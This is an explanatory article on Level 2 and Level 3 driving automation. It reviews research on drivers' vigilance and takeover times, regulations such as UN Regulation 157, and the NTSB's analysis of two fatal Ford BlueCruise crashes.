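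Some governments had doubts too. In January, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The chair of the drafting group replied that each round of amendments added new uses and was not meant to repair safety deficiencies, which doesn't answer the question. Norway welcomed the stricter monitoring but worried that the assistance was coming too close to full automation. The amendments still passed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

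### Removing the need for a timely response

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, once worked on a car that would hand control back to its driver. Google lent early versions to employees for motorway driving and filmed them napping, putting on make-up and playing with their phones at up to 56 mph (90 km/h). John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that these drivers find it hard to take over because they have lost track of what is happening around them. The company dropped the idea and set out to build a car that never needs its passenger to drive.

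This reasoning applies even to careful drivers. If the automation works well, a sensible person will learn that watching it is usually a waste of time, and more reminders would contradict what that person has correctly noticed. Waymo's observations came from an informal trial inside the company, so they show what some people did but not how many would do it. The prototype also predated modern camera monitoring.

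Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, reach a similar conclusion from a small study on British roads. Twelve people each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 40 minutes, with a safety driver beside them. Eleven of them kept their hands off the wheel at least once for the 60 seconds it then took to trigger a warning. Four were confused about whether Autopilot was on. One driver did not notice the visual warning for 15 seconds, seemed baffled by the sound that followed, and put their hands back on the wheel only when the safety driver intervened.

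The researchers did not track the drivers' eyes, and a driver with free hands may still be watching the road. The drivers were also following instructions to switch between manual and automated driving for another study. Banks and colleagues base their argument more on decades of research into monitoring than on these 12 people. They argue that carmakers have given drivers an impossible task, so apparent "driver error" is really design error. In their view, only two roles protect the driver: controlling at least the steering or the speed, or leaving all the driving to a Level 4 car. They reject Level 3 as well as Level 2 because both rely on the driver as the last safeguard.

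Regulators have taken a less drastic approach. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 cars that keep their lane on motorways and similar roads, originally at up to 60 km/h and now at up to 130 km/h. While the system is on, it must handle every situation, including its own failures. When the driver has to take over, it issues a *transition demand*, the regulation's term for a takeover request. The cause may be a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen from a lorry.

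During the transition the car keeps driving, and it must turn on the wipers, lights or demister if the driver will need them. The transition ends when the driver takes over. If the driver does nothing, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, and brings itself to a stop. A severe fault can trigger this manoeuvre without that wait. If a collision is imminent, the car performs a separate emergency manoeuvre, braking or swerving without waiting for the driver.

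At the roadworks in Anhui, the Xiaomi was operating at Level 2, so the outcome depended on what its driver did in the few seconds after the alert. A car meeting Regulation 157 would have had to detect the roadworks early enough to give a proper takeover demand, or else deal with the barrier itself. A driver who takes over is still useful, because they can keep the car moving and avoid a stop in a live lane, but a slow response should lead to delay and inconvenience rather than deaths.

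According to UN News, the new global rules for driverless vehicles require the automation to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life, and must keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road.

Level 3 has had little commercial success. Honda leased out only about 100 cars with the first approved system in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany with Drive Pilot, which at first worked only in motorway traffic up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class because demand was low and the system was expensive. China, meanwhile, approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. The Changan model may be used on certain roads in Chongqing at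 up to 50 km/h, and the Arcfox model on certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. China's new safety standard for such cars suggests that it expects there to be more of them.

I suspect the commercial problem is partly a result of the safety rules.

A Level 3 car needs sensors and backup systems that let it operate without supervision for a while, but its owner can stop watching only on some roads and often only at low speed. A Level 2 car costs less to build and works in many more places because its driver handles whatever it can't.

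Without a human fallback, the machine must handle every failure itself. Banks and colleagues accept that their Level 4 option requires systems that are both reliable and failsafe before anyone sells them. A car can also start a minimal-risk manoeuvre only if it detects a problem. If it misses an obstacle and doesn't detect the error, it will keep driving, and a sleeping passenger won't correct it. The approach also needs somewhere safe to stop, which an aircraft in flight doesn't have.

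### Leaving the human in control

The third answer is to have the person drive all the time while the machine monitors for lapses. Machines don't get bored, so they are better suited to monitoring than people are, and the driver stays attentive and in practice because they have to keep driving. Bainbridge considered this arrangement, with some reservations about computer advice. Flight-envelope protection already works this way when a pilot is flying by hand, as does automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car.

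In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) argue for leaving the driver in control. They reason that attentive driving is probably much more common than distracted driving, so it would make sense to help drivers during their lapses instead of replacing them the whole time. The team, at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, tested the idea on 91 students in a desktop driving simulator.

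Each student drove once, for about two minutes and 45 seconds, while doing a memory task with numbers on a laptop to one side. The researchers did not tell the students which task mattered more. After about a minute a fallen tree appeared in the road, and about a minute later a stalled motorcycle. At the automation's speed of 70 km/h, students had about five seconds to avoid the tree and two to avoid the motorcycle. The researchers had set the automation to drive straight into both, as if it had failed to detect them.

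The researchers randomly divided the students into seven groups. Two supervised Level 2 automation, one with hands off the wheel and the other with a hand on it. One group drove with no automation. The other four drove themselves with a backup that could take over the steering and gradually slow the car. In two of these groups, the backup took over when an eye tracker classed them as distracted. In the other two, the car also had to be heading off the road or towards a collision. The researchers showed the backup's status to two of the backup groups and let the other two believe they were driving an ordinary car.

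| Group | Time classed as distracted | Score on the number task | No response to an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising, hands off | 76% | 79% | 12 of 26 |
| Supervising, hand on wheel | 74% | 68% | 4 of 26 |
| Driving with backup | 54% | 36% | 3 of 102 |
| Driving without automation | 53% | 44% | No collisions |

The clearest result was that people who were driving, with or without a backup, looked away far less than people who were supervising. Of the 13 hands-off supervisors, ten did nothing about the tree, although they had been told to monitor the car and correct its errors. Only two did nothing about the motorcycle, presumably because hitting the tree had served as a warning, which real drivers seldom get. Keeping a hand on the wheel helped supervisors a good deal with the tree, even though they looked away almost as much as the hands-off group.

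The safety result is much weaker than the 3 in 102 suggests. Drivers with backup hit an obstacle 45 times, while drivers without automation hit none. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of the 45 collisions to malfunctions in the simulated system. In another 19, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the automation. In five, the researchers did not record whether the driver was aware of the obstacle, and the last three are the ones in the table. They also measured the groups differently, using steering and brake records for the supervisors and an experimenter's notes for the drivers with backup.

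The 19 failed attempts matter because they are takeovers. A software error had doubled the eye tracker's thresholds, so drivers had to look at the road for four seconds before the system judged them attentive again, but the motorcycle left only two. A backup that takes control must eventually give it back, and if it does so too slowly, an alert driver ends up fighting the car.

The paper's preferred design, which acts only when the driver is distracted and the car is in danger, also had more collisions, with 33 in 50 encounters against 12 in 52 for the version triggered by distraction alone. Part of the gap may come from speed. The distraction-only backup slowed the car so often that the average driver covered 1.9 km in the time analysed. The motorcycle was about 2.3 km along the route, so some drivers may never have reached it. The slowing also made that version unpopular. When drivers could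 see the backup's status, they rated their satisfaction with it at 3.9 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for the preferred design and 5.7 for supervised automation.

Hiding the backup made no measurable difference. The researchers still favour hiding it, because people can't rely too much on a backup they don't know they have. That might work for three minutes in a laboratory, but owners would surely find out about the backup.

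Cabrall and colleagues call their results preliminary and warn against interpreting the absolute numbers, because the drives were short and people described the simulated car as "slippery". Their approach also gives up most of what buyers want from automation, because a driver who stays in control with the machine as backup gets no rest on a long journey. It also does not prevent the ordinary mistakes of attentive drivers unless the machine can recognise those too.

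In practice the approaches overlap. To earn full marks from Euro NCAP, a car must make its collision warning or automatic braking more sensitive within a second of the driver looking away, so that it acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. At 120 km/h, a car travels nearly seven metres in 0.2 seconds. The added sensitivity is a modest form of backup control that works whether the person is driving or supervising.

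### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement would disappear if people agreed on four questions of fact.

Level 2 driving depends on people monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and it is unclear whether they can keep doing so. Camera alerts can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, and if attention returns too, Level 2 can work as its supporters hope. Otherwise, stricter timers will produce drivers who look ready but aren't.

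Level 2 and Level 3 driving automation both depend on people taking over quickly and well enough. At Level 3, drivers have about ten seconds to take over, and they must succeed often enough that cars rarely stop in live traffic lanes. At Level 2, they sometimes have only two seconds. A similar problem arises whenever a backup system returns control to a person.

Supervisors must be able to do the job when the machine can't, but they may lose the skill if the machine does most of the work. Drivers who stay in control, with the machine as backup, practise on every trip, and robotaxi passengers don't need the skill.

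Greater reliability can outweigh worse takeovers. Suppose an improved system fails a tenth as often, but its supervisors have become less attentive and miss half of the failures instead of a tenth. The number of missed failures still falls by half. The improvement would backfire only if the share of failures that people miss grew more than tenfold, or if the remaining failures were much more harmful than the old ones.

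## Can people keep watching a system that rarely fails?

Level 2 driving relies on a person to keep checking a machine that is nearly always right. Bainbridge doubted that people can do this, based on laboratory research on vigilance. That research began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth how long a radar operator could usefully search a screen for submarines.

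### Clocks and gauges

Mackworth described his clock test in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, a person watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times every half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps instead of one, and the person had to press a key. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. After that the miss rate barely changed, reaching 28% in the last half hour.

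Mackworth also found that the decline largely disappeared if he told people after each signal whether they had caught it. A Level 2 driver seldom gets this feedback. When the driver misses a hazard, the car usually handles it, and the driver never learns the hazard was there.

Wiener and Curry had asked whether monitoring that is more demanding than watching a pointer also gets worse with time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept a marker on target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers had to catch the faults that the routine missed.

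For some volunteers, the automated routine corrected faults at a constant rate, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Volunteers with the changing routine caught 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for those with the constant one. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the joystick and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people caught nearly every failure, however reliable the routine was. The volunteers in the first experiment could therefore have monitored the gauges, but they gave their attention to the other tasks. The psychologist Neville Moray later objected to calling this complacency. He argued that someone with three jobs has to neglect something, and that nobody can say a person checked too rarely without first working out how often an ideal monitor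 would have checked.

In both laboratories, the event people had to notice came up every few minutes, far more often than a good driver-assistance system fails. People seem to miss more when events are rarer. The NTSB report on the BlueCruise crashes cites two experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to judge 80% of the clips correctly, and older viewers needed a little under half a second. When only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, viewers with a similarly brief look missed 57% of the hazards, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious and the viewers were looking straight at the screen.

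### Crashing with eyes on the road

Something similar happens in real cars. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reported three experiments with 106 drivers on a Swedish test track. The researchers and drivers all worked at Volvo Cars, but none of the drivers developed driving automation. Each driver supervised a Volvo that drove itself almost perfectly for about 30 minutes, following another car at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved round an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the Volvo would reach it.

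| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | A brief request to supervise | None | The car braked by itself; one driver steered before it did |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duties | To look at the road | 5 crashed |
| 3, first half | 30 | A half-hour class, with videos | To look at the road | 7 crashed |
| 3, second half | 30 | The same class | To look at the road and hold the wheel | 9 crashed |

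Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers in the first experiment looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One stared at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The reminders mostly stopped drivers from looking away. In the second experiment nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, and across the second and third experiments drivers had their eyes on the road about 93% of the time shortly before encountering the obstacle, compared with 76% in the first. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers in those two experiments hit the obstacle while looking at it. Drivers in the third experiment had taken a class, most of them within the previous two weeks, where they were told explicitly that the car would not detect objects on the road.

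Victor and colleagues call the cause an *expectation mismatch*: the driver sees the obstacle but wrongly expects the car to deal with it. One driver who crashed recalled thinking that "it might handle this". Eleven of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment realised too late that they had to act. These drivers had apparently learned more from half an hour of smooth driving than from the class. Waiting is an understandable mistake because, for most of the approach, a car that is about to brake looks exactly like one that isn't. When the obstacle appears three seconds ahead, the difference becomes obvious only when there is almost no time left.

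Experiencing a failure earlier in the drive did not reliably make drivers respond to a later one either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and after 8 to 18 seconds the car steered back by itself. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. By contrast, in the Delft simulator study by Cabrall and colleagues, supervisors who had hit a tree mostly reacted to the next obstacle. Perhaps drivers who see the car correct its own failure learn that they don't need to step in.

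Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the videos of the 76 drivers and timed their reactions. They also compared them by trust. After the event, each driver had rated on a seven-point scale how far they trusted the car to handle it:

| Trust in the car | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 |
| Middling | 4 | 0 |
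| Low | 26 | 0 |

The typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before. About half of those who crashed never steered, some never touched the wheel, and none braked. Making people hold the wheel didn't lead them to steer earlier, but it may help with other kinds of failure. Pipkorn and colleagues mention an experiment in which drivers who ignored reminders had to put their hands back on the wheel, and this made them better at catching a car drifting out of its lane.

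The link between trust and crashing appears very strong, but drivers rated their trust after the event. A driver who has just swerved round an obstacle has an obvious reason to report not trusting the car, and a driver who didn't react has to explain why. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association. Trust can't fully explain the crashes in any case, since 25 of the high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle.

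The 28% crash rate can't be assumed to hold on public roads. The participants knew they were in a study, had a safety driver on board, and faced a rubbish bag on a test track, which is not very frightening. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. No comparison group drove by hand, so the experiments can't show how many people would have hit the same obstacle without automation.

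*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found that drivers reacted to hazards later, and with less time to spare, when supervising the system than when driving themselves. How soon they first looked at the hazard did not differ consistently, so the delay seems to have come between seeing it and acting. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a similar result with cruise control. Ordinary cruise control only holds a speed, while adaptive cruise control also slows for the car in front. When the car in front braked and the adaptive system failed to respond, without any warning, its users braked later than people with ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to brake themselves.

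### Two crashes in hands-free mode

The NTSB report describes the inattention in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes in more detail. Both crashes happened at night, and each involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. The driver in San Antonio had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and police found no sign that this driver was intoxicated. The driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen when the Ford came up behind a Honda stopped in the middle lane. Nobody knows why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit.

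The Ford's records and the layout of the road give this sequence:

- *29 seconds before impact.* The car warns the driver, who has been looking away from the road for at least five seconds.
- *About 12 seconds.* The Honda comes into the line of sight, under street lighting.
- *8 seconds.* The car warns the driver again, after another look away of at least five seconds. The Honda is about 270 metres ahead.
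- *The last 5 seconds.* The driver's looks at the screen last 1 to 1.6 seconds each. The last of the three looks at the road is 0.2 seconds long and comes just before impact.

The NTSB gives conflicting figures for how long the driver looked at the road in those last five seconds. Its factual chapter gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds for the three looks together, and its analysis gives about one second. The higher figure is probably right. The camera system took a reading every 0.2 seconds, so three separate looks would count as at least 0.6 seconds, and two looks of 0.4 seconds and one of 0.2 would make one second.

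Each look at the road reset the car's five-second timer, and the system rated the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence. A driver who repeatedly looked at the screen for 1.6 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds could spend 89% of the time looking at the screen without ever hearing a chime.

A look that short gives a driver little chance of spotting a stationary car at night. According to the NTSB, the main clue on that stretch of road would have been *looming*, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer. Three seconds from impact, the image of a stationary car grows by only about 7% in 0.2 seconds. The driver later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Shortly before, another driver, who was controlling her speed manually, had come upon the same Honda and changed lanes just in time.

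The NTSB concluded that the driver was distracted by the screen and relied too much on the automation. The distraction is well documented, but the driver declined to be interviewed, so the NTSB inferred the overreliance from the pattern of glances and the driver's evident familiarity with BlueCruise. People also stare at navigation screens in cars with no automation, and one crash isn't enough to determine how much BlueCruise contributed.

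Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, the other Ford ran into two stopped cars on a motorway in Philadelphia. One had broken down, and the driver of the second had stopped to help. Both of their drivers died. This time the monitoring system recorded, with high confidence, that the Ford driver's gaze was on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. A photograph the system took two seconds before impact shows her sitting upright with her eyes open. Her left hand is above the steering wheel, holding a dark object that looks like a phone.

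Ford's software counts any gaze at the windscreen as attention to the road, even if the driver is looking at a phone held up between the wheel and the road. The NTSB examined the system with a test driver holding a phone upright and found that it didn't distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road. Investigators never got access to the driver's own phone, so they reported only that phone use was likely.

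This crash is much weaker evidence about supervision than the one in San Antonio, because so much else was wrong. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit at the time, and a blood test also found cannabis. The Ford was doing 72 mph in roadworks with a limit of 45. At that speed, the stopped cars were in view for about five seconds instead of nearly eight, and a car ahead that swerved round them at the last moment may have hidden them for part of that time. Newsday reported in 2026 that the driver faced a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, with no trial date set. Ford told Reuters that it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations, and AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that the company also pointed out the alcohol. A drunk driver might well have hit those cars even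 without a phone or automation. The case does show that a camera can indicate with high confidence that somebody is watching the road when they probably aren't.

### What drivers do on ordinary days

Crash investigators only see the drivers who crashed, so researchers study normal driving by recording people in camera-equipped cars for weeks. *Disengagement from Driving when Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), by Reagan and colleagues, followed 20 drivers for a month. Some of them drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as they had been at the start. They were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually, although the system required them to keep their hands on the wheel. The study was small, but it followed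 the same people as they got used to the system, which a half-hour experiment can't do.

*A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021) compared where Tesla drivers looked before and after 290 occasions when they chose to switch Autopilot off. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer. Looks down or towards the central screen that had nothing to do with driving were the longest and most frequent, and 22% of them lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not compensate with longer looks at the road.

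Simulator and road studies have mostly produced similar results. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, an experiment on warning sounds, summarises earlier findings that in hands-off Level 2 driving, people's gaze wanders more, and they look less at the centre of the road and less often at the places where hazards appear.

This evidence doesn't prove that drivers look away too much. People may switch the automation on when the road is quiet and save their texting for the same times, and the NTSB cites research suggesting that drivers disengage more when they think the risk is low. Moray's objection also applies here, since a person who looks away more on an empty motorway could be judging the risk reasonably. But the stretch of road in San Antonio was quiet too, and although light traffic lowers the chance of meeting a stopped car, it also means that the driver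 isn't expecting one.

Trust also builds up quickly. In *Do you trust me?*, drivers spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself, and then met a hazard that appeared without warning. Most of them did not intervene while the car took evasive action. The experimenters inferred trust from this rather than measuring it. The finding fits Victor and colleagues' account of how expectations form, but these drivers' expectations were correct and they were right not to intervene, since the car avoided the hazard.

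### What a camera can and can't correct

The San Antonio driver failed to look, while most of the Volvo employees who crashed were looking but wrongly expected the car to brake. A monitoring camera can detect a driver who isn't looking, and better software could also detect the upright phone in Philadelphia. But a driver who is waiting for the car to brake looks just like one who is about to brake, so the camera can't distinguish them until it is too late.

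Defenders of Level 2 can fairly reply that better monitoring would have caught the San Antonio pattern. Euro NCAP's rule on repeated glances away from the road sets a limit of ten seconds in total in any 30. The two long glances that set off the Ford's warnings lasted at least five seconds each and fell within about 26 seconds, so on a simple count the driver had reached the limit by the second warning, eight seconds before impact.

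That is no earlier than the warning the Ford gave, so any benefit would have to come from what the car did next. A car that kept count would not have treated the driver as attentive again after a 0.2-second glance, and it could have kept warning or started to slow down. If it had begun braking gently at the second warning, at 2 metres per second squared (about a fifth of what an emergency stop can achieve), it would have reached the Honda at roughly 25 km/h instead of 120. However, cars would sometimes slow down on a clear motorway because their drivers were fiddling with the radio, which would irritate those drivers and might surprise the people behind.

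Sanctions can also backfire when a car responds to apparent inattention by switching the automation off, because this hands the driving to someone who may not be paying attention. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one user described forgetting to nudge the wheel during a phone call, after which the car beeped and switched the automation off ("it'll kick you out").

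Where drivers look is partly related to what they expect, which helps the case for monitoring. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a further analysis of the test-track drivers, which found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road earlier in the drive, even though they were looking at the obstacle at the end. A system that tracked attention over half an hour, rather than five seconds, might therefore pick out many of the people who are likely to wait too long. It would be less useful if many of the drivers who didn't crash had also paid little attention earlier, because it would flag them too.

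Changing what drivers expect is harder, and the half-hour class didn't do it. A warning about the obstacle itself probably would, as Pipkorn and colleagues suggest, but the car can only warn of something it has detected. In Philadelphia the Ford's sensors registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, with zero confidence. Carmakers could also make the automation less smooth, so that drivers have to keep steering a little and never come to trust it completely, though a deliberately worse system may be difficult to sell. The 1993 gauge experiment supports the idea, because people caught far more failures when the routine's reliability kept changing. Parasuraman and colleagues later found that ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a session also made people better at catching failures afterwards. Victor and colleagues similarly conclude that either a car's automation should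 not depend on the driver, or the driver should share control all the time and be in no doubt about who is in charge.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The disagreement is mostly about which failure is more common, and a better version of the Volvo experiment could measure that. Researchers would randomly assign car owners to different monitoring systems and let them drive for several months. They would then ask the owners how much they trust the system, and test them and a group of manual drivers with a surprise obstacle on a track. If the owners with the strictest monitoring hit the obstacle no more often than the manual drivers, keeping people's eyes on the road is enough, and Level 2 can work much as its supporters hope. If they watched the road as much as the manual drivers but still crashed several times as often, camera monitoring will not make them reliable supervisors.

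Crash records don't yet show whether people can keep watching a system that rarely fails. The monitoring module in the two Fords saved only the last five seconds of the driver's gaze. A second module, which should have stored images of the road and the state of BlueCruise, saved two seconds before the Philadelphia crash and nothing from San Antonio. US rules don't require cars to record whether a Level 2 system was on. The European Union, the NTSB notes, requires 30 seconds of data on safety systems before a crash. Carmakers may not even hear about crashes. Ford learned about San Antonio from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about Philadelphia a month later, when the NTSB called. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 crashes reported to US regulators, and the NTSB suspects that this is largely because its cars report them automatically.

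Even complete crash records would leave out the drivers who looked up in time. Ford already receives some information about them from a random sample of its cars, which transmit a record whenever the monitoring system issues an alert or the driver's gaze returns to the road. Matching these records with near misses and hard braking could show how often inattentive drivers recover, and whether looking back at the road is usually enough to avoid a crash.

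## How quickly and how well do drivers take over?

A driver who looks up in time still has to bring hands and feet to the controls, understand the situation, choose what to do and do it. Most studies time only the whole sequence. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, timed parts of it separately, which shows where a distracted driver loses time.

### From the first look to the brake

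The 89 drivers sat in a full-size moving simulator owned by the carmaker Daimler. The simulated car followed an SUV along a motorway at 120 km/h while they typed texts and searched the internet on the central display. They first had two easy takeovers, with 12 seconds for each. Then, after about 26 minutes of automated driving, the SUV swerved round a broken-down vehicle at the last moment. The car issued a takeover request and began to brake gently, which left 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before a collision. Traffic filled the left lane, so the only safe response was to brake.

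Zeeb and colleagues sorted the drivers into three groups by where they had looked in the minute before the request. On average, the drivers who looked up least went 44 seconds at a stretch without seeing the road, compared with 9 seconds for those who looked up most.

| Step | Average time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.69 s |
| First hand contact with the wheel | 1.14 s |
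| Braking, drivers who looked up most | 1.63 s |
| Braking, middle group | 1.86 s |
| Braking, drivers who looked up least | 2.31 s |

The groups did not differ measurably in how soon they looked at the road or touched the wheel. The delay came afterwards, while drivers worked out what was happening and what to do about it. Zeeb and colleagues conclude that the warning sound triggers the early movements almost by reflex, but that drivers who have barely looked at the road take longer to understand the situation. However, the drivers chose how often to look up, so careful people may simply look up more and brake sooner.

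Of the 20 drivers who looked up least, nine crashed, compared with five of the 33 who looked up most. Only two drivers in the study hit the broken-down vehicle. The others who crashed hit cars in the left lane, so they had moved into traffic instead of staying in lane and braking. Takeover time alone would not have shown this mistake. The researchers had deliberately made the event hard and switched off the car's collision avoidance, so these crash rates don't apply to everyday takeovers.

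### The average of 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 mean takeover times, which averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each is the average for a group of people in one condition, though later papers sometimes describe them as 520 takeovers. The longest comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

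Zhang and colleagues also looked at studies that had tested two conditions against each other, and averaged the differences:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
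| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 s |

The last row is based on five or fewer studies for each type of alert. Someone watching a film can easily miss a purely visual alert. Once an alert includes sound or vibration, further refinements seem to do little to speed up the takeover. For example, alerts that also indicated where the hazard was did not make drivers faster on average, though they might help drivers choose the right action.

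The delay caused by a handheld device is less certain than the table suggests. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 means to account for other differences between the studies, the device added only about 0.6 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 20 metres in 0.6 seconds and 48 metres in 1.33 seconds, and either distance is enough to matter in an emergency. The delay probably occurs because a driver has to put the phone down before gripping the wheel. Zeeb's drivers worked a knob on the car's console, which may be why moving their hands to the wheel never limited how quickly they took over. The UN rule that cuts off films on the car's own screens does not affect handheld phones.

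The effect of practice suggests that 2.72 seconds is optimistic. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the averages include drivers who had just taken over once or twice. A driver who gets their first takeover request in months is more like a participant on the first trial.

Dense traffic also slows takeovers. In one experiment tabulated in the review by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 in dense traffic, whereas a phone conversation on the quiet road added only 0.18 seconds. This fits Zeeb's account, since a busier road takes longer to understand. Age had no consistent effect, even though some comparisons were between people of about 20 and people of about 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously or getting less absorbed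 in other tasks.

### Why more time makes drivers slower

Drivers with a longer time budget take over more slowly. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with plenty of time checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel, so a long takeover time in an unhurried experiment doesn't show that the driver couldn't have responded sooner. A short takeover time in an emergency may mean that the driver skipped the mirrors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a low average takeover time.

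The effect varies between the experiments in Liang and colleagues' review. In one, the mean rose from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds when the budget grew from five seconds to seven. In another, the mean was almost the same with a budget of four seconds (1.75 seconds) as with seven (1.79 seconds).

Part of the effect may also be an artefact of measurement. If a car reaches the obstacle after five seconds, researchers can't record a takeover time of six seconds. They usually leave drivers who never respond out of the average, so a short time budget removes the slowest drivers from the data and lowers the average takeover time.

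### Why so few studies use real cars

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. An experimenter can't send an unsuspecting person towards a broken-down lorry at motorway speed, and no two encounters on a public road are alike. Researchers also had few cars that could safely drive themselves without supervision. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, describes one solution. Volvo fitted a test car with a second steering wheel and pedals in front of the middle back seat, out of the participant's sight. A professional drove from there while the participant believed the car was driving itself.

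Simulators are better at showing which of two conditions leads to slower takeovers than at measuring how long takeovers take on real roads. Participants may react more slowly than they would in a real car because they face no real danger, or faster because they know that something is likely to happen.

The only large set of real-car figures in Liang and colleagues' review comes from four manufacturers, which reported 1,143 takeovers averaging 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's average. The drivers were most likely test drivers, who are paid to watch the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly an owner reading a book would take over.

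### The slowest drivers

At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres a second. It travels 98 metres in the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, and 253 metres in seven seconds, the time budget researchers use most often. On these figures the average driver has 155 metres left after taking over, and needs only about 80 to stop by braking hard on a dry road.

But crashes depend on the slow drivers, and an average reveals little about them. Estimating how many there are requires an assumption about how individual takeover times spread around the mean. Suppose that they follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. This gives a long tail of slow responses, as real takeover times have. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds. Then:

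- The variance of the logarithms is ln(1 + (1.5/2.72)²) = 0.266, so their standard deviation is 0.515.
- The mean of the logarithms is ln 2.72 − 0.266/2 = 0.868, which makes the median takeover time 2.4 seconds.
- Seven seconds is (ln 7 − 0.868)/0.515 = 2.09 standard deviations above that mean, and 1.8% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

So roughly 2% of drivers would still not have touched the controls when the car reached the obstacle. To stop within 253 metres, a driver has to start braking within 4.8 seconds, and about 9% would take longer than that. These calculations assume that the car doesn't brake before the driver takes over. If it does, as Zeeb's did, the driver has more time.

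The standard deviation of 1.5 seconds is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues report 1.45 seconds, but that describes how much the 520 averages differ from one another. Within the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the standard deviation among individual drivers was about 0.8 to 1.8 seconds, so 1.5 is plausible. With the same mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 0.8 would put about 3 drivers in 10,000 beyond seven seconds, and 1.8 would put about 3 in 100 beyond it. Two systems with the same average could therefore differ a hundredfold in how often the driver responds too late.

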